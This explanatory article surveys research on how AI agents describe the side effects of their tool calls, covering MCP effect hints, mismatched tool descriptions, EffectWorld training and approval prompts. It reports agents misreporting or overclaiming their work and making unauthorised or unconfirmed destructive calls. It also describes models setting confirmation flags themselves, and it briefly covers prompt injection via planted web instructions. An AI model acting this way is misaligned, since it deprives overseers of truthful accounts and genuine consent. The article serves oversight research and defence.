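# Training agents to describe the side effects of their own tool calls honestly

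## Tool calls, side effects and what counts as an honest description

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it delete files, send messages, change database records and spend money. It does these things by making tool calls, which are structured requests that cause a program to carry out an operation. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, decides whether to allow an action or accept a piece of work, and often has to rely almost entirely on the agent's own description. If that description is wrong, the oversight fails even if every step of it was carried out. Researchers and AI companies have therefore begun to measure how well agents describe the effects of their actions, and to train them to do so honestly. Most of the published training concerns descriptions written after the work, and much less of it concerns descriptions given in advance.

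### The agent loop

The model requests tool calls, and other software runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the output back as a tool result. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation.) The model reads the result and either requests another call or stops. The recorded sequence of calls and results is the agent's trace.

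This arrangement limits what an agent can know about its own actions. Claude receives only the schema the developer wrote and the result the tool returns, never the tool's code. If an effect appears in neither, the agent can only check for it with another call or infer it from what it knows about similar software.

### Two meanings of "side effect"

In programming, a function has a side effect if it does anything observable beyond reading its inputs and returning a value. Saving a file is a side effect in this sense, even though it is usually the purpose of the call. Anthropic uses the term this way when it lists sending an email, writing a file and updating a record as examples of actions with side effects.

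In AI safety, "side effect" usually implies damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase on the way because its reward doesn't account for vases. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It gives the real example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

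The programmers' sense of "side effect" suits tool calls better, so here the term means any change outside the conversation that a tool call causes, whether or not anyone asked for it. Overseers need to hear about the effects they requested, because a requested deletion may have failed. They also need to judge for themselves which effects are welcome, and they cannot do that if the agent leaves out the ones it considers harmless.

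OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a similarly broad list of side effects. It includes purchases, emails, deleted files, wider permissions, work delegated to another agent, and web requests that contain sensitive user data. These requests are easy to overlook because fetching a page looks like reading. If the page's address contains the user's social security number, the request sends that number to whoever runs the site, even if nothing changes on the user's machine.

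Safety researchers are concerned with what we will call "unrequested effects", side effects that the user neither asked for nor authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures these automatically by counting the successful writes in a trace, excluding those the user authorised and a small allowance for bookkeeping. On 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks given to 11 models, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorised write, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark treats any write before a clarifying question as unauthorised. Without those tasks, the share among successful runs is 4.1%. The count also ignores how much harm a write did, so a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer.

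### Effects and baselines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers, as one remedy for side effects, penalising an agent for any change to its environment. This requires a baseline against which to measure change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind examined the options in small simulated worlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step their agent received the task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The aim was to make agents disturb their environment less. An honest description requires only the comparison of s with s′, and the effects may be as large as the user likes so long as the description includes them.

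The obvious baseline, the state before the agent did anything, also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In one of the simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it if the agent does nothing. The missing sushi still counts as a change from the starting state, and with two of the three deviation measures, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

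Comparing with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive but creates another. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and under several of the penalties the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues got the best results with a narrower counterfactual, in which the agent skips only its latest action.

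Both baselines apply to tool calls. Strictly, an effect of a call is a difference between the state after the call and the state at that same moment had the call not run. The state just before the call is a practical stand-in because it is easy to compare against, and it gives the same answer where nothing changes unless the agent acts. In a live system, the answers can differ. If a colleague edits a shared calendar in the same second, a before-and-after comparison wrongly attributes the edit to the agent. If the call switches off a nightly backup, the comparison shows the changed setting but not the backup that is missing the next morning.

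It also helps to take a new baseline before each call. If an agent deletes a folder and later restores it, comparing only the start and end of the job would miss the deletion, even though someone may have needed the folder while it was gone.

Delayed effects are harder to handle. Krakovna and colleagues compare two versions of the world over time, one with the action and one without, with the agent idle afterward in both. They could do this because they had a perfect model of a tiny world, but nobody has such a model of a company's email system. Inaction can also be a poor baseline. In their example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so coffee spilled in the car would not count as an effect. In practice, an overseer works with observed effects, meaning changes established from records that the agent cannot write to, such as a mail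 server's log.

### The cancelled meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting in a shared calendar. Before making the call, the agent declares only one effect, "event deleted". The call does delete the event, but it also emails a cancellation notice to six attendees and releases the room, which another team can now book. The user might have wanted to speak to the attendees first, or to keep the room.

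Commercial calendar software behaves much like this. Microsoft's *Delete event* reference page says that deleting a meeting from the organiser's calendar sends a cancellation message to the attendees. The program that made the request gets back only a success code with an empty body, so the result doesn't mention the emails. Google's *Events* documentation describes a setting that controls which guests are notified, and warns that some emails may go out even when an older version of the setting is off. Google's response is also empty. Slipstick, a help site for Outlook users, says the room should show as free at the next scheduled update after a meeting is cancelled, so a comparison made one second after the call could miss the change.

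What the agent can know depends on how the developer described the tool. The description of Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent* clearly states that attendees are notified, that the deletion cannot be undone, and that the agent should confirm with the user first. It also warns that deleting a recurring meeting removes the whole series by default.

### Declarations and reports

An agent can describe a tool call before it runs, in a declaration of what the call will change, and afterwards, in a report of what the agent did and what resulted. A declaration is a forecast, so it can be wrong simply because the tool does something undocumented. Errors in a report are harder to excuse because the results are already in the trace. An overseer who reads an accurate declaration can still stop the call, but after an accurate report they can at best repair the damage.

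Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, similarly separate a coding agent's records into a stated plan, a log of executed calls, and a final self-report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log, so the log can be used to check both. Their plans are not quite declarations, because they list intended actions and may leave out the effects. An agent could follow the plan "I'll update the handler, then run the tests" exactly without having told anyone what the test run would do to the database.

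These accounts reach overseers through several channels. Approval prompts ask a person to allow a call before it runs, and OpenAI wants its models to use them to state what information will be sent, who will receive it and whether anything about the recipient or the request looks suspicious. A developer who has delegated a task and stepped away gets a final summary on returning. Coding agents also submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that human reviewers depend on the attached description to learn the intent and scope of the change. Agents also pass records of their work to other agents, which may build on them without any person reading them.

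### Honesty and accuracy

An agent's account can fail because the agent was mistaken or because it stated something other than what it had reason to think. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that distinguishes the two. They put a model under pressure to assert something false, and separately asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, counting consistent answers as its belief. The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from that belief, in a setting where the statement is meant to convince someone. It is inaccurate when the belief itself is false. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60), so a good score on one is poor evidence of a good score on the other.

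The definitions need some adjustment for tool calls. An account is accurate if it matches what happened, and honest if it matches what the agent has grounds to believe, given the tool descriptions, arguments and results available to it. An overseer can find those grounds in the trace, but would have to question the agent separately to elicit its beliefs. This standard of honesty is also stricter than everyday usage, since it makes a careless claim dishonest even when nobody can show that the agent intended to deceive. That seems right for oversight, because an agent that never looked at the result should not get credit for sincerity.

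Neither definition covers an agent's explanation of why it acted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes unfaithful explanations, which leave out what drove an answer, from overclaims, which misreport the actions performed.

Under these definitions, all four combinations of honesty and accuracy can occur. An agent is both honest and accurate if, when using Macro's calendar tool, it declares that the call will delete the event and notify the attendees, and the call does both.

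An honest account can be inaccurate if the software between the model and the program alters the call. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had issued in real work on Windows machines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed commands through a tool that changed 12.0% of those containing code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. The agent's trace then contains a correct command and no error message, so the agent has good reason to report success.

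An agent's account can be dishonest or inaccurate even if the agent did everything it describes. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent started a plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real one, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, though the test gave no grounds for saying so, and the user's next attempt hung.

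An account can be accurate and still dishonest. Suppose an agent reports, without checking, that last night's backup completed, and it did. Anyone who checks the backup server will find the statement true. They can tell that the agent was guessing only from the trace, which contains no call that could have established whether the backup completed. A training reward for accuracy alone would reinforce the guess.

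### Omission

"Event deleted" is true but leaves out effects that the overseer needs to know about. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their benchmark and test only explicit falsehoods. OpenAI says a model commits a form of lying when it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also asks its models for a legible account of side effects, especially those the request did not clearly imply. If the details are extensive, the model should put the key points first and offer a fuller record on request.

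Whether an omission matters depends on what the overseer needs to know. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compute omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. This is a useful measure of coverage, but it treats every action alike. An agent that mentions the one file it deleted but not the forty it only read may have told the user everything important. Work the agent didn't do, such as a test it never ran, can matter as much as the effects of its actions.

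An omission is dishonest only if the agent had grounds to know better. An agent that has Macro's description and reports only "event deleted" has withheld the fact that the call sends emails. But if a tool's description reads only "deletes an event", that report may be all the agent can vouch for. It could still add that it doesn't know whether attendees will be notified, so that the user can find out before allowing the call.

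## Effect labels attached to tools

An agent sees only what the developer has written about a tool, so developers need a way to state what the tool changes. Macro does this in prose, which other software can't easily act on. An effect label gives the same kind of information in machine-readable form. It might mark a tool as read-only or as one that destroys data, and the application running the agent can use the label to decide whether to ask a person first.

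### The Model Context Protocol and its four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools, defines one widely used set of labels. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar or a database runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools for it. The user's application, called the client, fetches the list of tools and passes it to the model. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its inputs, and may also have "annotations" that describe how it behaves.

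The annotations include four yes-or-no hints about effects. They date from March 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the latest revision, of 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for programmers, gives these definitions and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
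| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only when the read-only hint is false. By default, the client should assume that a tool with no labels changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

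A careful developer would label the tool that cancelled the meeting as destructive and open-world. The client could then warn the user before the call, but none of the hints can express that six people will get an email or that another team can take the room. The labels are also set per tool, so they are the same for a private reminder as for a meeting with six hundred guests.

Even a correct label can mislead. A tool that fetches web pages is read-only by MCP's definition, but its requests can leak private data, and only the open-world hint gives any warning of that. MCP also contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A developer could therefore defend labelling an email tool as non-destructive because it only adds a message to a mailbox, even though the user can't take the message back.

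### Why clients must distrust the hints

Server developers label their own tools, and nothing in the protocol checks the labels. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

This rule came out of a dispute that the Model Context Protocol maintainers recounted on the project's blog in March 2026. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

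The objection applies most strongly to the read-only hint, which mainly serves to let a client skip a confirmation. Skipping it makes sense only if the client trusts the hint. A "destructive" hint is safer to act on, because if it is false the user only has to answer an unnecessary question, whereas a false "read-only" hint can lead to the loss of their files.

The maintainers recommend using hints to inform decisions but enforcing guarantees with stricter controls, such as network restrictions or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). They also note that most clients treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it. As of March, no client displayed the annotations in its approval prompts. Applications differ in whether the hints affect approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that the coding agent Codex CLI consults them, while some developer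 toolkits ask for no approval by default.

Another limitation is that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool for searching email is fairly harmless alone. If the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can plant instructions on a page that lead the agent to find private emails and send them out. The maintainers are considering proposals for labels that would help clients notice such combinations. In its charter, the Model Context Protocol group working on annotations also raises the question of labels that change from one call to the next. These could distinguish deleting a private reminder from cancelling a meeting with guests, which would make them much more like declarations.

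### What servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how often developers use the hints. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. They didn't call any of the tools, so their census records what servers declare about their tools, not what the tools do. It also leaves out servers that users install on their own machines.

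The destructive hint is present on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those tools also have a read-only label, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint applies to only 12.9% of tools, and just 3.1% are labeled as possibly destructive.

A single publisher, Pipeworx, supplies 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0% of the total, and sets all four hints on every one of them. Removing its tools greatly changes how common labels appear to be, but has little effect on the two figures that carry information about destruction:

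| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive hint set, but tool is read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive hint applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Tool asserts destruction | 3.1% | 3.2% |

One combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. Trofimov and Novikov attribute this to a template, and caution that a hint's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose it for that tool.

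The 3.1% can't be read as an estimate of how many tools can destroy data, because about a quarter of the tools have no hints at all. A client that follows the defaults has to treat all of these as potentially destructive, so it will warn users about many harmless tools. A client that ignores the defaults will leave some dangerous tools unmarked. Labels were less common in a smaller sample. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, and explicit security guidance in only 7.0% of tool descriptions.

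Even a complete set of hints would leave out much of what an agent needs to give an honest account. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent books a trip on a €1,500 budget. It reserves a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, finds that it has overspent, and cancels both. The hotel booking disappears, but the flight is non-refundable. The agent could not have learned this from the hints in advance, because none of them covers whether an action can be undone.

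Reports have a similar problem when a call gets no response. If an agent tries to pay an invoice and the connection drops, the payment may or may not have gone through, and an honest agent should report that it doesn't know. The idempotent hint indicates whether the agent can safely retry, but no hint indicates how to find out whether the first call worked.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

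The census could not establish whether the labels were true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined a closely related question by comparing tools' descriptions with their code. Their sample contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They counted a tool's name, input schema and prose as its description, but didn't test the four hints.

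They define a mismatch formally. Let Φ stand for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on the environment, with the subscripts "claim" for the description and "act" for the code. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

In words, either the tool does something other than what its developer described, or it has at least one effect that the description leaves out. The condition on effects covers only omissions, so a description can list an effect that never occurs without violating it.

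To apply this definition at scale, the researchers built a program called DCIChecker. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then submits the code and the description to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, asking once whether they are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, it prompts the model a third time to weigh the reasons given for each.

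The procedure uses opposite prompts because the model's verdict depends heavily on how the question is worded. On 400 tools the researchers checked by hand, the "consistent" prompt alone caught 47.2% of the mismatches. The "inconsistent" prompt caught all of them, but 21.2% of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. The full procedure caught 97.5%, and 4.0% of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

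DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description to check, or 11.2%. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the flagged tools made up 9.9% of the whole sample. At least one tool was flagged on 35% of servers. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because 5 of the 200 cleared tools that were checked by hand turned out to be mismatched. If the same proportion holds for all the tools it cleared, DCIChecker missed about 380, and the rate among tools with descriptions is closer to 13%.

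Shi and colleagues sort the mismatches into seven types. Four concern the tool's function and make up 75.2% of cases: the tool does less than its developer described, does more, does something else, or has a description that is too vague. Doing less is the most common type, at 35.4%. The other three, which make up 24.8%, are undeclared side effects: heavy use of computing resources, changes to stored data or settings, and sending data elsewhere. They count each case only under its main type, so the number of tools with undeclared side effects is probably higher than that percentage suggests.

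Some of the examples would matter a great deal to an overseer. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploaded the file to an external service. Another was supposed to save generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submitted orders immediately.

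Mismatches like these can occur without malice. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they never finish. The rule about trusted servers therefore solves only part of the problem, because a company's own server can also have an out-of-date description.

### False descriptions passed on in good faith

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract the text of a confidential contract, and the agent finds a PDF tool. The agent declares that the conversion will happen on the user's machine. The user approves the call for that reason, but the tool uploads the contract. The agent's declaration was honest but inaccurate, and the agent will probably repeat the mistake in its report unless the tool's result shows the upload.

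Training the agent to be more honest would not prevent this, because without reading the code, it cannot tell this tool from one that really does work locally. Penalising it for the inaccuracy might teach it to hedge about every tool, which would make its declarations less useful. A better declaration would attribute the claim: "According to its description, this tool works locally, but I haven't confirmed that."

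False descriptions can also change what the agent does. An agent that reads the exchange tool's description has good reason to leave the confirmation to the tool, and then nobody asks the user to confirm.

An agent can rely on a tool's description in good faith only until it sees evidence that the description is wrong. If the PDF tool returns a link to a file on someone else's server, the agent has such evidence, and an honest report has to mention it. When the trace contains no such evidence, an overseer can still catch a false label by comparing it with a state diff, which lists what changed.

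### EffectWorld

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) studied what becomes possible when every tool has detailed labels. In October 2026 they introduced EffectWorld, a simulated environment for training and testing small language models. They wrote both the tools and the labels.

The idea comes from type-and-effect systems in programming languages, which John Lucassen and David Gifford developed in a 1988 paper. These systems label each piece of code with the regions of memory it may read or write. A compiler can use the labels to work out which computations have no effects and which it can safely reorder. Kovalenko and Redchych apply the same approach to tool calls.

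Every tool in EffectWorld has one of four effect types, and each type comes with a rule of conduct:

| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
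| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected later | Move a calendar event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The boundary between the last two types depends on an action's consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it, even though it technically only adds a message. Classifying actions this way avoids the loophole in MCP's distinction between destructive and additive changes.

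Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which is independent of its effect type. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, since cancelling it twice has the same result as cancelling it once. Creating a calendar event is an ordinary write but isn't idempotent, since doing it twice produces two events. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Jiapeng Li (2026) in which frontier agents mistakenly repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

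The third label is the footprint, which lists the resources a call reads and writes. The tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes that one event, while the tool that searches for events may read all of them. Footprints are more specific than MCP's hints because they depend on the call's arguments. A program can use them to check whether an agent read an event before changing it, or whether two calls affect the same data.

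These labels let a program, called a replay verifier, judge an agent's behaviour without a human or a second language model. The verifier reruns the recorded calls in a fresh copy of the world. It marks a trace as safe if the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and it read the relevant data before each write. To pass a task, the agent must also reach the goal, include the required facts in its final answer and leave everything else unchanged.

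The verifier needs correct labels and an environment that researchers can reset, and real MCP servers often provide neither. If a developer marks a destructive tool as read-only, a verifier that relies on the label will accept an unconfirmed deletion as safe.

### What training on EffectWorld achieved

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on example traces that followed the rules. They mixed these traces, which covered office work such as email and calendars, with public data on tool use. They stated the rules in words in the model's instructions, but in the main experiments they never showed it the labels.

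On new tasks of the kinds used in training, the success rate rose from 53% to 99%. On a harder held-out set, which added unfamiliar kinds of request and irrelevant tools, it rose from 52% to 81%. In an online shop whose tools were all new to the model, it rose from 74% to 83%.

The improvement on the held-out set was large only for familiar kinds of task. Average success on those rose from 46.3% to 99.3%, compared with a rise from 57.3% to 59.7% on the eight unfamiliar kinds. For example, when two contacts shared a first name, the model never asked which one the user meant, either before or after training.

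The habit of asking for confirmation transferred poorly to new tools. On the 498 office tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and the first fine-tuned version made none. But on the 547 shop tasks, unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 7 to 24 after training. On the 28 tasks that called for buying something, the fine-tuned versions paid without asking 13 to 19 times.

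Three other small models showed the same pattern. Their unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 after it. Their starting figures were low partly because they got so little done, with none completing more than 14% of the shop tasks before training. Qwen3-4B had completed 74%, so this doesn't explain its low starting figure.

The researchers think the model had learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before destructive actions in general. They tested this by writing the labels into the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the training data needed many more names. A different method, which trained the model to prefer good actions over bad ones, cut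 the number of unconfirmed calls to 5. But it also reduced success in the shop to 67%, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone.

These results come from models with at most four billion parameters, so they may not hold for much larger ones. But they show that a model can follow a safety rule perfectly on familiar tools and break it on new ones, even when the rule is in its instructions.

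EffectWorld trains models to act as the labels require, but not to describe effects. The proposal that a model makes before a destructive call resembles a declaration, but the verifier checks only that the user agreed to it. The simulated user agrees to anything it recognises as a proposal, even one that names the wrong item. A model could therefore leave out important effects and still pass.

The training comes slightly closer to honest reporting because some versions learned from examples of mistakes, including answers that claimed a change the model had not made. Adding these and other bad examples did not lead to higher success on the held-out set or the shop tasks than further training on good examples did.

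## What a person sees when asked to approve a tool call

The simulated user in EffectWorld agrees to anything it recognises as a proposal, but a real person has to decide from the text on the screen. How much their approval is worth depends on who wrote that text, what information the writer used, and whether the action that runs is the one described.

### One command, from request to execution

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from the coding agent Codex. A user asked the agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. The model wrote a short shell script that stops if the file is missing, and otherwise makes the substitution and searches for both words. Codex showed the user the script, asked whether to run it, and offered to stop asking about the editing command it contained.

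This prompt is accurate because it shows the command itself, but the user has to work out from the code that it will change one line of one file. Short commands can be even less informative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt shows none of that code.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 reports. The user's decision to let the agent act without asking contributed in 80, including a few of the same ones.

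Many approval prompts include prose alongside the code or in place of it. Sometimes the tool's developer writes this prose, as in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, which always shows a confirmation dialog for tools from extensions but lets the developer customise the message. Such a message can go out of date, just as a tool description can. In other products the agent summarises its own action, and researchers have shown that an attacker can make these summaries misrepresent what the agent is about to do.

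The application can also assemble the text from the call. Cloudscape Design System, a set of interface guidelines from Amazon Web Services, gives an example for a call that lists a project's open pull requests. One sentence explains that the tool only reads data, and a block underneath shows the server, the tool's name and the exact arguments. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that users can notice private data leaving their machine.

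### Who asks the user

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't require any particular mechanism. The application can prompt the user before it forwards a call. The server can also send a question back for the application to relay to the user, a process the protocol calls elicitation.

*When Neither Side Confirms* examines both possibilities in source code. The researchers sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry and looked for destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90% of these tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Another 8.9% can run once the model itself sets a confirmation flag.

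The researchers then traced the default behavior of 41 open-source projects that connect models to such servers: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building applications. By default, all of the kits and 16 of the applications lack an approval step. When the researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications, the application did not enforce human approval in 60.7% of pairs. Including the kits raises the figure to 74.9%.

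These percentages count combinations of software, not calls, so a rarely used tool in a rarely used application counts as much as a popular pair. They also depend on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5%. Language models did most of the labelling, and people who checked a sample thought some of the "destructive" actions were reversible. But a larger, less detailed survey supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found a blocking approval step in only 37.2% of 1,723 applications.

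Part of the problem is that server developers and application developers each expect the other's software to request confirmation. One server for mapping software skips confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, client applications already control destructive calls. If a user connects it to an application with no approval step, the user sees no confirmation request. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that do request confirmation by default, but 130 of them can still run when the application can't relay the request to the user. Of those, 30 run without confirmation, and the other 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

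Such a flag might be an argument called `confirm`, which must be true before the tool deletes anything. The model that chose the call also fills in this argument, so the flag doesn't ensure that a person has approved the deletion. The researchers asked agents to delete a note titled "old draft" from a server that required the flag. With the coding agent opencode and four of the software kits, the model set the flag itself. Nothing went wrong, because the user had requested the deletion, but the server received a confirmation that no person had given.

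The flag therefore amounts to the agent stating that the deletion is approved, and the server can't tell whether anyone approved it. To check, the server would need an answer from outside the model, such as a click in the application or on a web page that the agent can't reach. Some servers instead return a preview and a code that the model must send back, but the model can return the code without showing the preview to anyone. The preview might still help an agent notice its own mistake, but this exchange can't replace a person's consent.

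### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets out what an approval step would need in order to be trustworthy, and calls the property "consent integrity". Let A be the action and R(A) the text that the person sees. The definition has four conditions:

1. A trusted component outside the agent produces R(A) from A itself, never from the agent's account of A.
2. R(A) includes the facts about A that matter for security, such as data sent over the network, passwords read, or files destroyed for good.
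3. The person reads R(A) and answers over a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer on their behalf.
4. No different action A′ ≠ A can run under the consent given for R(A).

The principle "what you see is what you sign" comes from cryptographers' work on digital signatures. It requires the display to match the signed content faithfully. When someone signs an electronic document, the computer signs a string of bytes, but the person sees only what some program displays from those bytes. If the display is wrong, they can put a valid signature on something they never read. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency prevent this by sending the payment details straight to their own small screen, so a compromised computer can't alter them on the way.

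Weng points out that agents are harder in two ways. In a wallet, a trusted component displays the transaction, whereas many agents summarise their own actions. Payments are also easy to display, since the bytes decode into an amount and a recipient. An agent's action may be a command that starts a program that runs a script, and no analyser can work out the effects of every program. Weng therefore weakens the second condition. The trusted component must show every relevant fact it can extract, and if it can't classify an action, it must label it "uninspectable" instead of letting it pass as safe.

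The fourth condition is easier to meet. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent permissions, describes an agent preparing to publish a make-up quiz for one student. Before asking for approval, the agent records the exact action, including the student, the opening and closing times, and the preconditions that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The program computes a digest of this record, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. The teacher's approval applies only to that digest, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the program computes the digest again and rechecks the preconditions. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

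### Missed actions and excess prompts

Weng built a prototype that analyses shell commands, writes the approval text and binds each approval to a digest of the action. The prototype doesn't implement the protected channel or the controls that would force every action through the analyser; Weng assumes both exist.

To limit prompts, the prototype keeps a list of trusted tools and lets their actions through without a prompt if it detects nothing dangerous in them. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let 10.0% of them through without a flag, all of which used trusted tools. Some of these misses were fairly harmless, such as creating a folder. It marked about two-thirds of the flagged commands only as uninspectable, so a person would have learned that there might be a risk but not what it was.

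The prototype did much worse on ordinary work. On 28,798 everyday commands from a second public catalogue, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, nearly always because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. The catalogue gives a rare command the same weight as a common one, so the rate in daily use could well be lower. Even then, adding tools to the list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through.

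*When Neither Side Confirms* reports a similar trade-off for MCP tools. The researchers calculated what would happen in the 25 applications if developers changed the defaults in different ways:

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Applications relay every question from a server | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
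| Applications ask unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse to run unless a person answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of pairs with a destructive tool. The last is a share of pairs with a tool that looked suspicious but was harmless. Asking about every tool that isn't labelled safe would catch most of the destructive tools that are now missed, but would raise needless prompts from 32.5% to 82.6%. The 5.4% still missed would be destructive tools that are labelled safe.

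Needless prompts waste time, and they also lead people to stop reading prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been unusually careless. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that each extra prompt makes the others less effective.

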